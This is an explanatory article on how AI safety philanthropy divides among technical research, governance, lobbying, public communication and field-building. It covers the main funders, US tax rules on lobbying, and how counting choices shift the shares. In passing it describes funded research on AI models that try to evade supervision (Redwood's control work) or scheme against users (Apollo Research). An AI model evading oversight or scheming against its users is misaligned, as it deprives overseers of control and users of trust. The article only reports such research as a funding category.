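# How AI safety philanthropy divides among research, policy and public advocacy, and how that is measured

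## Who gives the money and what it pays for

AI safety philanthropy is private giving that aims to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Donors worry, for instance, that people will use AI to make weapons or seize power, or that AI systems will escape human control. In the mid-2010s the whole field ran on a few million dollars a year, but by 2025 the largest funder alone was committing hundreds of millions. AI companies and governments also pay for safety work, but their spending is not philanthropy.

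Donors fund activities ranging from laboratory experiments to street protests, and no official statistics show how much goes to each. People want to know the split because it suggests which approach donors think will work. Some donors hope to influence AI companies and governments through expertise, so they fund better science, better-drafted rules and advisers whom officials trust. Others think companies and governments will act only under public pressure, so they fund campaigns. Spending is only a rough guide to the effort behind each approach, partly because costs differ so much. A research group needs computing power and salaries that compete with those of AI companies, while a protest group runs largely on volunteers.

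### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder by a wide margin. It was Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) also turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports. Its AI fund covers technical safety, governance and policy, and "capacity building", according to a summary for grant-seekers, Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. Its staff find most grantees themselves and do not wait for applications, as Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes in its digest of the field's funders. (Manifund is itself a small funder, with a website where anyone can post a proposal.)

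The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", holds little money of its own. It collects applications and invites outside evaluators to judge them on behalf of a donor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been the donor since 2019, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the method. Each evaluator enters a curve for each applicant, showing how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how far to defer to each. Software combines the two sets of curves, and the donor can adjust the result. In 2025 the twelve evaluators were split into three groups, which could disagree sharply. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, got nothing from the "Main" group, $7,000 from "Freedom" and $318,000 from "Fairness", plus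 $431,000 from a simulated evaluator that averages everybody's curves. A total from this fund therefore depends on which evaluators it invited that year as well as on what the donor wants.

Longview Philanthropy mostly directs other people's money. According to its *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, it recommends grants to donors who give more than $1 million a year and runs some funds of its own. One of these, Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, in research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy. The split of money among those areas is not public, and Longview offers the fund's report only to people considering giving more than $100,000.

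Two European funders have narrower interests. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit dating from 2019 and formerly called Polaris Ventures, funds work on conflict between AI systems, misuse of AI by malevolent people, and the welfare of AI systems. Its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, from which many of these funders come, lists the Cooperative AI Foundation as a past grantee and early stakes in the AI company Anthropic as a past investment (EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*). Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare, so the figure of up to $100 million a year in Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site, covers more than AI. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain with a Swedish sister foundation, pools gifts from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China. Manifund reports that Astralis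 refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy.

The Long-Term Future Fund supported people whom bigger funders tend to miss. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that housed it. The average grant was a little over $40,000, and many went to individuals. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most of its grants to be below $150,000.

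The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, both campaigns and makes grants. In March 2023 it organised the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Its eight grants for 2025 included $1 million to HITRECORD, the media company of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and it runs a standing programme that pays people to make videos and other content about AI risk. A list of its grants shows only part of its spending on persuasion, because it omits what the institute spends on its own campaigns.

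The newest large giver is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its "AI resilience" grants fund defences against biological and cyber attacks, work on the safety of AI models, and work on AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million of these grants. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of them by 1 November, so outsiders could not sort them by activity.

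### Five activities, and the work that feeds them

Technical safety research is scientific work on making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and it includes tests of what models can do. Redwood Research, for example, works on "AI control", meaning ways to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to evade supervision. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

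Governance research is the study and design of laws, standards, company practices and international agreements on AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI does this work, which does not include campaigning for particular measures. Lobbying is contact with legislators or officials to change specific legislation or rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, lobbies in Washington for controls on the export of advanced chips, among other things. Funders often label both kinds of work "policy", so a reader of a grant list cannot tell from that word whether the money paid for a report or for a meeting with a senator's staff.

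Public communication covers journalism, films, videos, advertising and other work meant to influence what the public knows or thinks about AI risk. It includes the work of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains and supports reporters. Grassroots activism organises members of the public to write to politicians, petition, march or protest. PauseAI Global does this to support a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, and in 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1.5 million for it. Lobbying, public communication and grassroots activism together make up advocacy. That label fits journalism poorly, because journalism need not argue for anything, so anyone adding up advocacy funding has to decide whether to include newsrooms.

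Field-building means courses, fellowships, events, career grants and offices that bring people into AI safety work of any kind. BlueDot Impact started in 2022 by running training courses. It received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and then became a funder itself. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 small grants worth $9.15 million in total, nearly all of them that year. Field-building is hard to classify as research or advocacy, because someone who finishes a course may go on to a laboratory, a think tank or a campaign.

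Few organisations do only one of these activities. FAR.AI does both technical research and field-building, and a single year's commitments of more than $30 million, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, were to pay for both. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users, received its 2026 grants as one sum for "AI scheming and governance work". Epoch AI publishes data on AI progress that researchers, officials and reporters all use, so it could reasonably be classed as technical research, governance research or public communication.

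Grant records rarely settle such cases, because so many grants are for general support, which an organisation may spend on anything it does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list gives "General support" as the purpose of its grants to METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Tarbell, and PauseAI Global, a protest movement. Anyone classifying these grants must rely on what they know of the organisation, then either assign the whole sum to its main activity or guess how it is divided.

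### What US law allows each organisation to do

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $772,000 for its Action Fund. The two are separate legal bodies because of tax law.

The Center is a 501(c)(3), the ordinary type of American charity, named after a section of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only to a limited extent. Under the vague default test, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what the charity does. Most charities can instead choose a numerical limit, which allows lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of annual spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. Under that limit, a charity that spends $5 million a year may spend $400,000 on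 lobbying, but only a quarter of that, $100,000, on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill.

These limits on lobbying cover only attempts to influence legislation. A charity can meet officials about a regulation, make a film about AI risk or hold a march without lobbying in this sense, as long as it does not press for or against a specific bill. PauseAI US, the American counterpart of PauseAI Global, is a 501(c)(3), so a list of charities can include advocacy groups as well as research organisations.

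The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation. It may lobby without limit on matters that serve its purpose, and may support candidates as long as election work is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts to it, which makes giving more expensive than giving to a charity. For example, under the rules in force since 2026, a donor with an income of $2 million who gives $500,000 to a charity gets no deduction for the first 0.5% of income given away, here $10,000. The remaining $490,000 saves a top-rate taxpayer at most 35%, or $171,500, so the gift costs the donor $328,500. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $500,000.

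A political action committee, or PAC, works to elect or defeat candidates. An ordinary PAC can give money directly to campaigns but may accept no more than $5,000 a year from any one person. A "super PAC" can take unlimited sums but must spend them independently of the candidates it favours. Both must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(3) may not contribute to either, but a 501(c)(4) may give to a super PAC. Because a 501(c)(4) usually does not have to name its donors publicly, the original source of the money can be hard to trace.

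Private foundations face further restrictions when they give to a 501(c)(4). A private foundation is also a 501(c)(3), but it usually gets its money from one person, family or company, and Congress regulates it more tightly than a charity with many supporters. For such a grant, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility", which means investigating the recipient beforehand, signing a written agreement on how the recipient will use the money, collecting regular reports, and accounting for the grant to the tax authorities. If it fails to do this, it owes a tax of 20% of the grant. The paperwork deters many foundations, but the larger obstacle is that the agreement must bar the recipient from spending the grant on lobbying or elections. So a foundation can fund a 501(c)(4) only for work that a charity could have done. These rules don't apply to individuals who give from their own taxed income,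 which makes donors like Tallinn unusually important to groups such as the Action Fund.

Foundation money can still help fund some lobbying, because a foundation may give general support to an ordinary charity that lobbies within its legal limit, as long as the foundation does not earmark the grant for lobbying. The grant record then shows only "general support".

Charities that make grants face similar pressures. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that some of the most exciting grants, including grants for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, had been legally complex or had risked the reputation of the fund's host charity. Over time the manager had come to consider fewer of them. This is one person's account, and the manager added that most of the fund's grants raised no such trouble and that the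 fund's successor will still consider the difficult ones. Much of the fund's remaining money went to Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026 and uses the same evaluation method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Individuals, companies and 501(c)(4) groups can all apply to it. Its first round was to distribute about $45 million, but by 1 November the platform had not published the list of recipients.

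## How counting rules change the answer

Grant records list recipients, amounts and dates. Calculating the percentages that went to research, policy and advocacy requires decisions that cannot be made from the records alone, and some of these change the result by ten percentage points or more. Two grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, show how.

In April 2025 the funder recommended $11,510,081 over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards, international governance and "compute governance", meaning rules about the chips and data centres that AI depends on. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists the grant as general support. In September 2025 it recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI. The funder's description, reproduced in Longterm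 Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, mentions a larger technical research team with a new internship and fellowship programme, a governance team, and related costs. FAR.AI announced only its total 2025 funding, not what each funder gave.

### The year of the award or the years of the work

If we count, for now, the whole FAR.AI grant as technical research and the whole institute grant as governance research, technical research gets 71% of the combined $40.2 million. But FAR.AI's grant covers one more year of work. Per year, FAR.AI gets $9.6 million and the institute gets $5.8 million, which lowers the technical share to 62%.

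Calendar years give other answers again. If each organisation spends its grant evenly from the month of the award, technical research gets 42% of the pair's spending in 2025, 62% in 2026 and 87% in 2027. In 2028 it gets everything, because the institute's grant has run out. (In practice the funder might well renew it, and the renewal would show up as another lump.)

Counting a multi-year grant in full in the year it is awarded shows what a funder decided that year, but it favours whichever activity gets the longer grants. Spreading the grant over its term shows how much work is under way, so that is the figure to compare with staff numbers or annual budgets. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, counts grants at award, which makes Open Philanthropy's yearly totals jump about. For example, it counts all of an $11 million, five-year grant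 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, in 2021.

The amount promised can also be much larger than the amount paid. By late September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press figures that Manifund collected. A total based on commitments would be about four times as large as one based on payments.

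### Dividing a mixed grant

The 71% also depends on ignoring FAR.AI's fellowships and governance team, for which the funder's description gives no amounts. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI expected to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to support at least 20 fellows annually, so training will probably be a real expense. But a fellow who stays a few months costs much less than a permanent researcher, so headcounts can't be used as shares of the money. The fractions in this table are assumptions, chosen to be modest.

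| How FAR.AI's grant is divided | Counted | Technical research | Field-building | Governance research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical | At award | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| All technical | Per year | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| One fifth to field-building | At award | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| One fifth to field-building | Per year | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| One fifth to field-building, one tenth to governance | At award | 50% | 14% | 36% |
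| One fifth to field-building, one tenth to governance | Per year | 44% | 12% | 44% |

So the same two grants can show technical research with well over twice the money of governance research, or the two exactly level.

### Titles, recipients or activities

An estimator can avoid guessing how to split a grant by assigning all of it to one category, based on either its recipient or its title. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records a further grant to FAR.AI in April 2025, worth $6.65 million over two years, for events, outreach and other programmes that help build the fields of AI safety research and governance. Sorting by recipient counts both FAR.AI grants as technical, so technical research gets 75% of the money in the three grants, but the share falls to 61% if the April grant is classed as field-building because of its title. An estimator who looks only at the funder's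 AI programme misses the April grant, because the funder filed it under a separate programme for capacity building.

Grant titles don't always show what the money pays for. In February 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI received $2,995,207 under the title "General Support" and $441,613 under "AI Governance Field-building", according to Open Philanthropy's published grant list. Going by titles, field-building got 13% of that money. But in *GovAI General Support November 2024*, which covers a smaller grant, the funder describes the centre as a group that does research and "helps build the AI governance research community", so some of the 2025 general support money presumably pays for field-building too.

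Leaving out general support distorts the split. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's $11.5 million is all general support, so dropping it would make the original pair 100% technical. A separate column for unallocated money avoids that distortion, but the column would be large and wouldn't show which activities the money supports. The best method is to divide each grant in proportion to what the organisation spends on each activity, but that takes time and requires detailed accounts, which many organisations do not publish. Manifund's Trace database, which covers thousands of grants, uses AI to assign most of its cause tags and carries a warning that they may be wrong.

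### Where field-building goes

Funders can count courses and fellowships as a separate category, or count each under the work its trainees go on to do. They do not agree on this, and Coefficient Giving is inconsistent. It funded FAR.AI's fellowships from its AI programme, and its call for governance proposals, summarised in *Request for Proposals*, also invited training and mentorship programmes. Its capacity-building programme accepts proposals for "media, communications, etc.", according to *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*. A total for the capacity-building programme therefore includes some public communication and misses some training. Longview counts talent pipelines into government as policy work in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for its Emerging Challenges Fund.

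Following the trainees seems more exact, but it requires records of what they did next, sometimes years later, and the answer changes whenever they change jobs. A separate category is simpler, but readers may not notice whether a percentage includes field-building money in the total. In the third row of the table, technical research has 57% of all the money but 67% of the money excluding field-building.

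### Money that passes through two funders

FAR.AI is also a grantmaker. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million to pass on to others for technical safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page acknowledges the gift and lists recipients, including Nicholas Tomlin at UC Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of superhuman systems such as chess and Go programs. A tally that adds FAR.AI's grants to Open Philanthropy's can count up to $12 million twice, all of it as technical research.

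The remedy is to delete one of the two records. McAleese left out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made up about half of the fund's money, and kept the fund's own grants. The data then still shows who finally did the work, though this method can shift the money into a later year.

Double counting is harder to remove when the regranter also does other work. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million in all, so outsiders can't tell whether its small grants came out of the $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving. Leaving out the $25.6 million also leaves out the money for BlueDot's courses. Leaving out the small grants gives the correct total but hides what they paid for.

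Manifund warns that the rows of its funder table overlap. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's website, so both funders' totals include that sum. Manifund judges that this double counting doesn't much change the big picture. That is plausible for the overall total, because Coefficient Giving is so much larger than the other funders, but less plausible for a small category, where one grant counted twice can be a large share.

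Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions* says that it typically does not pay grants directly. It recommends them to Good Ventures, to its own Action Fund, or to its donor-advised funds, which are accounts at outside charities. Anyone who adds those bodies' tax filings to Coefficient Giving's list therefore counts the same grants twice.

### Which funders and causes belong

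Both grants in the worked example come from one funder and plainly concern AI, but the boundaries are less clear across the whole field. Most tallies start from the well-known AI safety funders and so miss gifts from general-purpose foundations. The Packard Foundation, a large one, gave $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from around the world. Searching by heading would not easily find these grants, because Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance".

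AI safety also overlaps with other causes. McAleese counts only work on risks from advanced AI, such as extinction, and leaves out privacy, fairness, disinformation and effects on jobs. But Open Philanthropy's list of advanced AI grants includes $2.32 million to a group called Global Shield for "Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy", a phrase that would also cover pandemics and nuclear war. Few grants in that list have "advocacy" in the title, so counting all of this one rather than part of it noticeably changes the advocacy share.

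Published lists omit some grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, an older version of the funder's rules, explained that it withheld some grants to groups working on contentious political issues because publicity could help their opponents. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, describes such cases as rare and says the databases cover the vast majority of grants. But campaigns are more likely than laboratories to need this secrecy, so published lists probably understate advocacy somewhat.

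Whether to count companies' own safety teams is a bigger question of scope. McAleese estimated their cost by multiplying guesses at team size by typical salaries, then doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other overheads. For DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller AI company, that came to about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. Even if none of that had gone to technical research, adding the four company teams would have made technical research 41% of the combined total. The guesses date from when the teams were small, and the companies have grown enormously since, so if their safety teams were counted now, they would probably far outweigh everything else in the total.

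The uncertainty is greater for universities. McAleese's estimates run from $220,000 a year, counting only academics with ties to effective altruism, to $64 million, also counting others whose research bears on safety. McAleese's best guess was about $1 million.

Some government programmes contain philanthropic money, so a philanthropic tally cannot simply leave them out. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million safety research programme for 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has both philanthropic and company backers but does not publish how much each contributed. Anyone compiling a tally must also decide whether to count gifts in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that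 it valued at $250 million over five years. Manifund leaves this out of its main table.

### Epoch AI, which fits several categories

McAleese places Epoch AI, which publishes data and forecasts on AI progress, under governance, along with the Centre for the Governance of AI. That is reasonable, since such forecasts matter largely because they help governments and others plan. Epoch AI could also count as technical research, because its FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is designed to measure what models can do, which is technical work by the usual definition. It could also count as public communication, because reporters use its data, or as forecasting, which the Transformative AI Fund lists separately from both technical safety and governance.

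Grant titles do not settle how a grant should be classified. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI $70,000 for "FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements", which looks technical. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* records another $188,558 from Open Philanthropy for "worldview investigations", which looks more like strategy. The largest sums are for the organisation as a whole. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years, for more testing and data work and new programmes on the economics of AI.

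With that renewal added to the original two grants, all counted at award, technical research receives 89% of the total if Epoch AI is classified as technical research and 27% if it is classified as governance research. Careful analysts who agreed on everything else could therefore publish either figure, depending on how they classified Epoch AI.

### Where governance research shades into lobbying

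A think-tank researcher might write a paper on chip exports, explain it to a senator's staff, and then answer questions from officials drafting an export rule. US tax law would count little or none of this as lobbying, though many people would call part of it that. The lobbying limits on charities cover only attempts to influence specific legislation, so a briefing on how chips are smuggled doesn't count, and neither does a conversation about an agency's rule. The law also exempts nonpartisan research, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves. Technical advice that a committee has requested in writing is exempt too.

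Federal lobbyist registration follows a different law, which does cover contacts with senior executive branch officials. But it does not treat employees as lobbyists if they spend less than 20% of their time lobbying over a three-month period, so a researcher who spends one day in ten on such meetings need not appear in the register.

Funders are often paying partly for influence on policy. FAR.AI says its new governance team will work with policymakers in the US, Britain and the EU on standards and on ways to verify companies' safety claims. Open Philanthropy gave the Institute for Security and Technology $240,597 for an "AI Chip Export Control Initiative", a title that could describe either a study or a campaign. An estimate that counts lobbying only from legal filings will therefore classify much of the effort to persuade officials as governance research. Funders often combine lobbying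 and governance research as "policy", which avoids having to separate them but hides how much money goes to persuasion.

### Checking a published split

- Does the money belong to the year of the award, or to the years in which grantees spend it?
- Which funders are in, and do company teams, universities or government programmes count?
- Where did general support go? If there is no column for unallocated money, someone assigned it to an activity.
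- Is field-building separate, and does it contain any media work?
- Did the estimator remove regranted money, and which of the two records did they delete?
- Who or what sorted the grants, and did they go by title, by recipient or by activity?
- Does "policy" include contact with officials, and under whose definition of lobbying?
- When did the estimator download the records? The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 grant was $2,916,898 in Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy Strategy General Support* and $3,011,895 on the Good Ventures page after an update that July.
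- Does the headline survive if the largest mixed grant moves to another category?

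## Estimates from organisations' budgets, 2014 to 2017

Adding up organisations' budgets instead of funders' grants can avoid some of these counting problems, because an organisation spends each dollar only once, however many funders the dollar passed through. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) was the first published attempt to split AI safety spending by type of work. It added up the budgets of the organisations then in the field for 2014 to 2016 and forecast them for 2017. Seb Farquhar worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity that promotes effective altruism, which published the estimate in February 2017.

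### How Farquhar built the estimate

Farquhar counted only organisations "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence", meaning the danger that machines far more capable than people will destroy humanity or its future. Projects made the list if they described themselves as AI safety work or if people in the field pointed them out. Farquhar left out near-term AI policy work, as well as mainstream computer science that might turn out to help, such as methods for proving that software behaves as intended.

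The list has 45 entries, and several universities appear more than once. Farquhar took the budgets from fundraising pages, grant announcements, annual reports and conversations, and guessed in a few cases, such as the $20,000 listed in 2016 for a small Yale team studying the international politics of AI. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, Farquhar counted its budget in proportion to the share of its projects on the subject.

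Companies did not publish safety budgets, so Farquhar asked some of their researchers, and people outside the companies, how much time each researcher spent on safety. Farquhar counted each full-time researcher as $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. The $450,000 for OpenAI in 2016 therefore represents one and a half full-time researchers, and the $150,000 for Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, represents half of one researcher's time.

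The Future of Life Institute awarded a round of research grants in 2015, mostly to universities. Farquhar assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because money takes months to get through a university's administration, and counted the grants accordingly.

This assumption greatly affects the totals. Working back from the 2016 amounts, the grants on the list come to about $4.7 million. If Farquhar had counted them in the year of award, estimated spending would have been about $8.0 million in 2015 and $4.8 million in 2016, a fall of 40%, whereas Farquhar's method shows spending doubling. The split hardly changes, with technical research getting between 71% and 72% in both years under either method.

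### The totals and the split

Farquhar put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

| Millions of dollars (share of total) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 0.95 (54%) | 2.35 (72%) | 4.66 (71%) | 5.66 (56%) |
| Strategy | 0.80 (46%) | 0.93 (28%) | 1.50 (23%) | 2.14 (21%) |
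| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.17 (3%) | 1.10 (11%) |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.19 (3%) | 0.16 (2%) |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 (1%) | 1.00 (10%) |
| Sum of the rows | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.06 |

The table above differs from Farquhar's published figures in two ways. The 2017 rows add up to about $10.1 million, not the published $10.5 million, and Farquhar did not explain the gap. The published summary also seems to have the ethics and outreach rows swapped. It shows outreach rising from $170,000 in 2016 to $1.1 million in 2017, but the individual entries show that nearly all the new money was for two academic programmes on ethics and values, at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon University, with $500,000 each. The table follows the entries.

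In 2014 the field consisted of two organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did mathematical research on how to make a superintelligent machine safe, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied humanity's long-term prospects. The split that year is the ratio of their budgets. Spending nearly doubled in 2015, mostly because the California institute grew and companies began to hire safety researchers. It doubled again in 2016, when the Future of Life Institute's grantees started work. About a third of 2016 spending came from that grant round, if we include the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint project run from the Future of Humanity Institute. A few grantmaking decisions therefore had a large effect on the 2016 percentages.

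Excluding company teams, technical research accounts for 54% of philanthropic spending in 2014, 64% in 2015, 62% in 2016 and 45% in the 2017 forecast. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, but Farquhar grouped it with industry. Counting it as philanthropy raises the 2016 share to 65%.

Farquhar's "strategy" is the closest category to governance research, but it is broader. In 2016, $700,000, almost half of the category's total, went to the Future of Humanity Institute's work on what Farquhar called macrostrategy, meaning very large questions about humanity's future. The category also included a University of Michigan project on AI threats to the financial system and a Cornell project on computational complexity. The 23% is therefore better read as an upper limit for governance research among the groups on the list.

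Farquhar recorded no lobbying or grassroots activism. Of the $190,000 spent on outreach in 2016, only $30,000 clearly went on public communication, for the Future of Life Institute's media work. This was less than half of one percent of all spending recorded for that year. The rest of the outreach money paid for a conference, an academic project and a programme for school students. Farquhar added that the two oldest institutes did significant outreach within their ordinary budgets, and that *Superintelligence* (2014) arguably counted as outreach too. The book, by the Oxford institute's director Nick Bostrom, brought the subject to a wide audience.

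### Whether non-technical work fell behind

Farquhar concluded that non-technical spending had not kept up with the field, and wrote that strategy budgets grew only about 20% in 2016 while total spending doubled. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with Farquhar's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt, repeated the conclusion later in 2017.

In Farquhar's own numbers, strategy spending rose by 61%, from $0.93 million to $1.50 million, not by 20%. The 20% may be left over from an earlier draft, since Farquhar revised the post within a week of publishing it. Strategy still grew more slowly than technical research, which rose by 98%. But ethics, outreach and rationality training started from nothing in 2016, and with them included, non-technical spending grew by 104%, slightly faster than technical research.

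The conclusion holds better over two years. Between 2014 and 2016, technical spending grew almost fivefold, while non-technical spending slightly more than doubled. But nearly all of that gap opened in 2015. Because there were only two organisations in 2014, the expansion of one of them and a few company hires were enough to produce it.

Farquhar thought the cause was more a shortage of people than of money. There was a fairly clear path into technical research, but nobody had laid one out for strategy, so Farquhar suggested creating a master's or PhD course. Otherwise the field might lack people to advise policymakers on long-run questions, or to keep safety researchers in touch with each other and with the rest of AI research.

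Outreach was scarce for a different reason, according to Farquhar, who wrote that all the organisations were "stepping carefully" for fear of framing the issues in an unconstructive way. He suggested that it might be worth filling the gap in the next year or two. If that is right, the tiny sum for public communication was at least partly a deliberate choice. But Farquhar described these views as tentative and based them only on the spending figures and some short conversations.

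It was also hard to estimate how much strategy was worth. Another colleague, Max Dalton, built a mathematical model of how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. According to the Future of Life Institute interview, the model suited technical projects best, because their results are easier to observe. A funder who relied on such models would find technical grants easier to justify, whether or not they did more good.

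### How much the guesses matter

The figure of $300,000 per company researcher is the most obvious guess in the estimates, but changing it has a fairly small effect on the technical share. Doubling it raises the 2016 share from 71% to 77%, and halving it lowers the share to 67%.

Team sizes affect the estimates about as much. Farquhar put Google DeepMind's safety spending in 2016 at $1.0 million, enough for a little over three researchers for a full year, but wrote in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that most of the team had joined at the very end of the year. If DeepMind spent only $400,000 on safety in 2016, the figure listed for 2015, the technical share for 2016 drops to 68%.

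The choice of which organisations to count can change the result further. The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, spent $920,000 in 2015. Farquhar counted none of that, but counted $40,000 for 2016 and an assumed $1 million for 2017. If the centre's full 2016 budget were counted, assuming it matched 2015 spending, the technical share that year would fall from 71% to 63%. The jump to $1 million also explains part of the apparent fall in the technical share in 2017, which would be forecast at 62% rather than 56% without the centre.

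A bigger omission from Farquhar's 2017 forecast was a $27 million centre that the MIT Media Lab had just announced. Farquhar reasonably left it out because its plans were still vague, but its announced funding was four times what the whole field spent in 2016. The forecast also excludes the Future of Life Institute's next grant round and a new research centre under the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

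Farquhar expected the Future of Humanity Institute and its strategy centre to spend $1.8 million on AI strategy in 2017. The institute itself expected to spend about £1.3 million that year, roughly $1.6 million at the time, on all its work, including biotechnology. Against that budget, Farquhar's strategy forecast was too high by at least $200,000, or about a tenth. Farquhar's entry for the institute without the strategy centre is $1.3 million, the same number as the institute's budget in pounds, so somebody may have forgotten to convert it to dollars.

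Counting by organisation also leaves the problem of mixed grants. Farquhar sorted projects roughly, using their websites and grant abstracts, and counted the Future of Humanity Institute's entire general budget as strategy, although the institute did some technical work. Each fifth of that budget spent on technical research would add two percentage points to the technical share in 2016.

The amount of work done per dollar varied between organisations. Farquhar noted that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI could cost about ten times as much in the estimate without doing ten times as much work. Several researchers had made such moves, so the estimate exaggerates the growth of technical effort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also had a high budget relative to its research staff, at $1.75 million for seven research fellows, or $250,000 each. Some of the new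 strategy groups paid their members little or nothing, so their work barely appears in the figures.

The estimate suggests that technical research took roughly three fifths to three quarters of spending in 2015 and 2016, strategy took most of the rest, and there was almost no organised advocacy. The 2017 figures are much less reliable. Farquhar called them "a very loose guess", and they reflect both the scope changes above and assumptions about how fast new centres could hire.

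### Attempts to repeat it

Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of Farquhar's estimates. His forecast for 2017 was never replaced with actual spending, and later estimators mostly used grant databases, which funders update. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, for example, adds up grant programmes to get about $111 million for 2024. It also gives Farquhar's 2017 figure as about $9 million, which is his forecast without the Center for Applied Rationality. Farquhar's numbers and the grant-based ones don't form a single trend, because his count what organisations spent, including company teams, while the later ones count what funders awarded.

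The closest successor is a survey for MATS Research, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers. In spring 2026 a contractor tried to find every organisation in the field, whatever kind of work it did, and to estimate its staff and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. Brodski (2026) described the work in *AI safety ecosystem research notes* and expected MATS to publish the results later that year, but they had not appeared by early December.

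The notes suggest that the method has become harder to apply. Farquhar could talk to people at many of the important organisations, whereas Brodski had to decide which of dozens of websites belonged to active groups and which to abandoned projects. Some people held senior posts at several organisations at once, often because they had funded them, so a headcount could include them several times.

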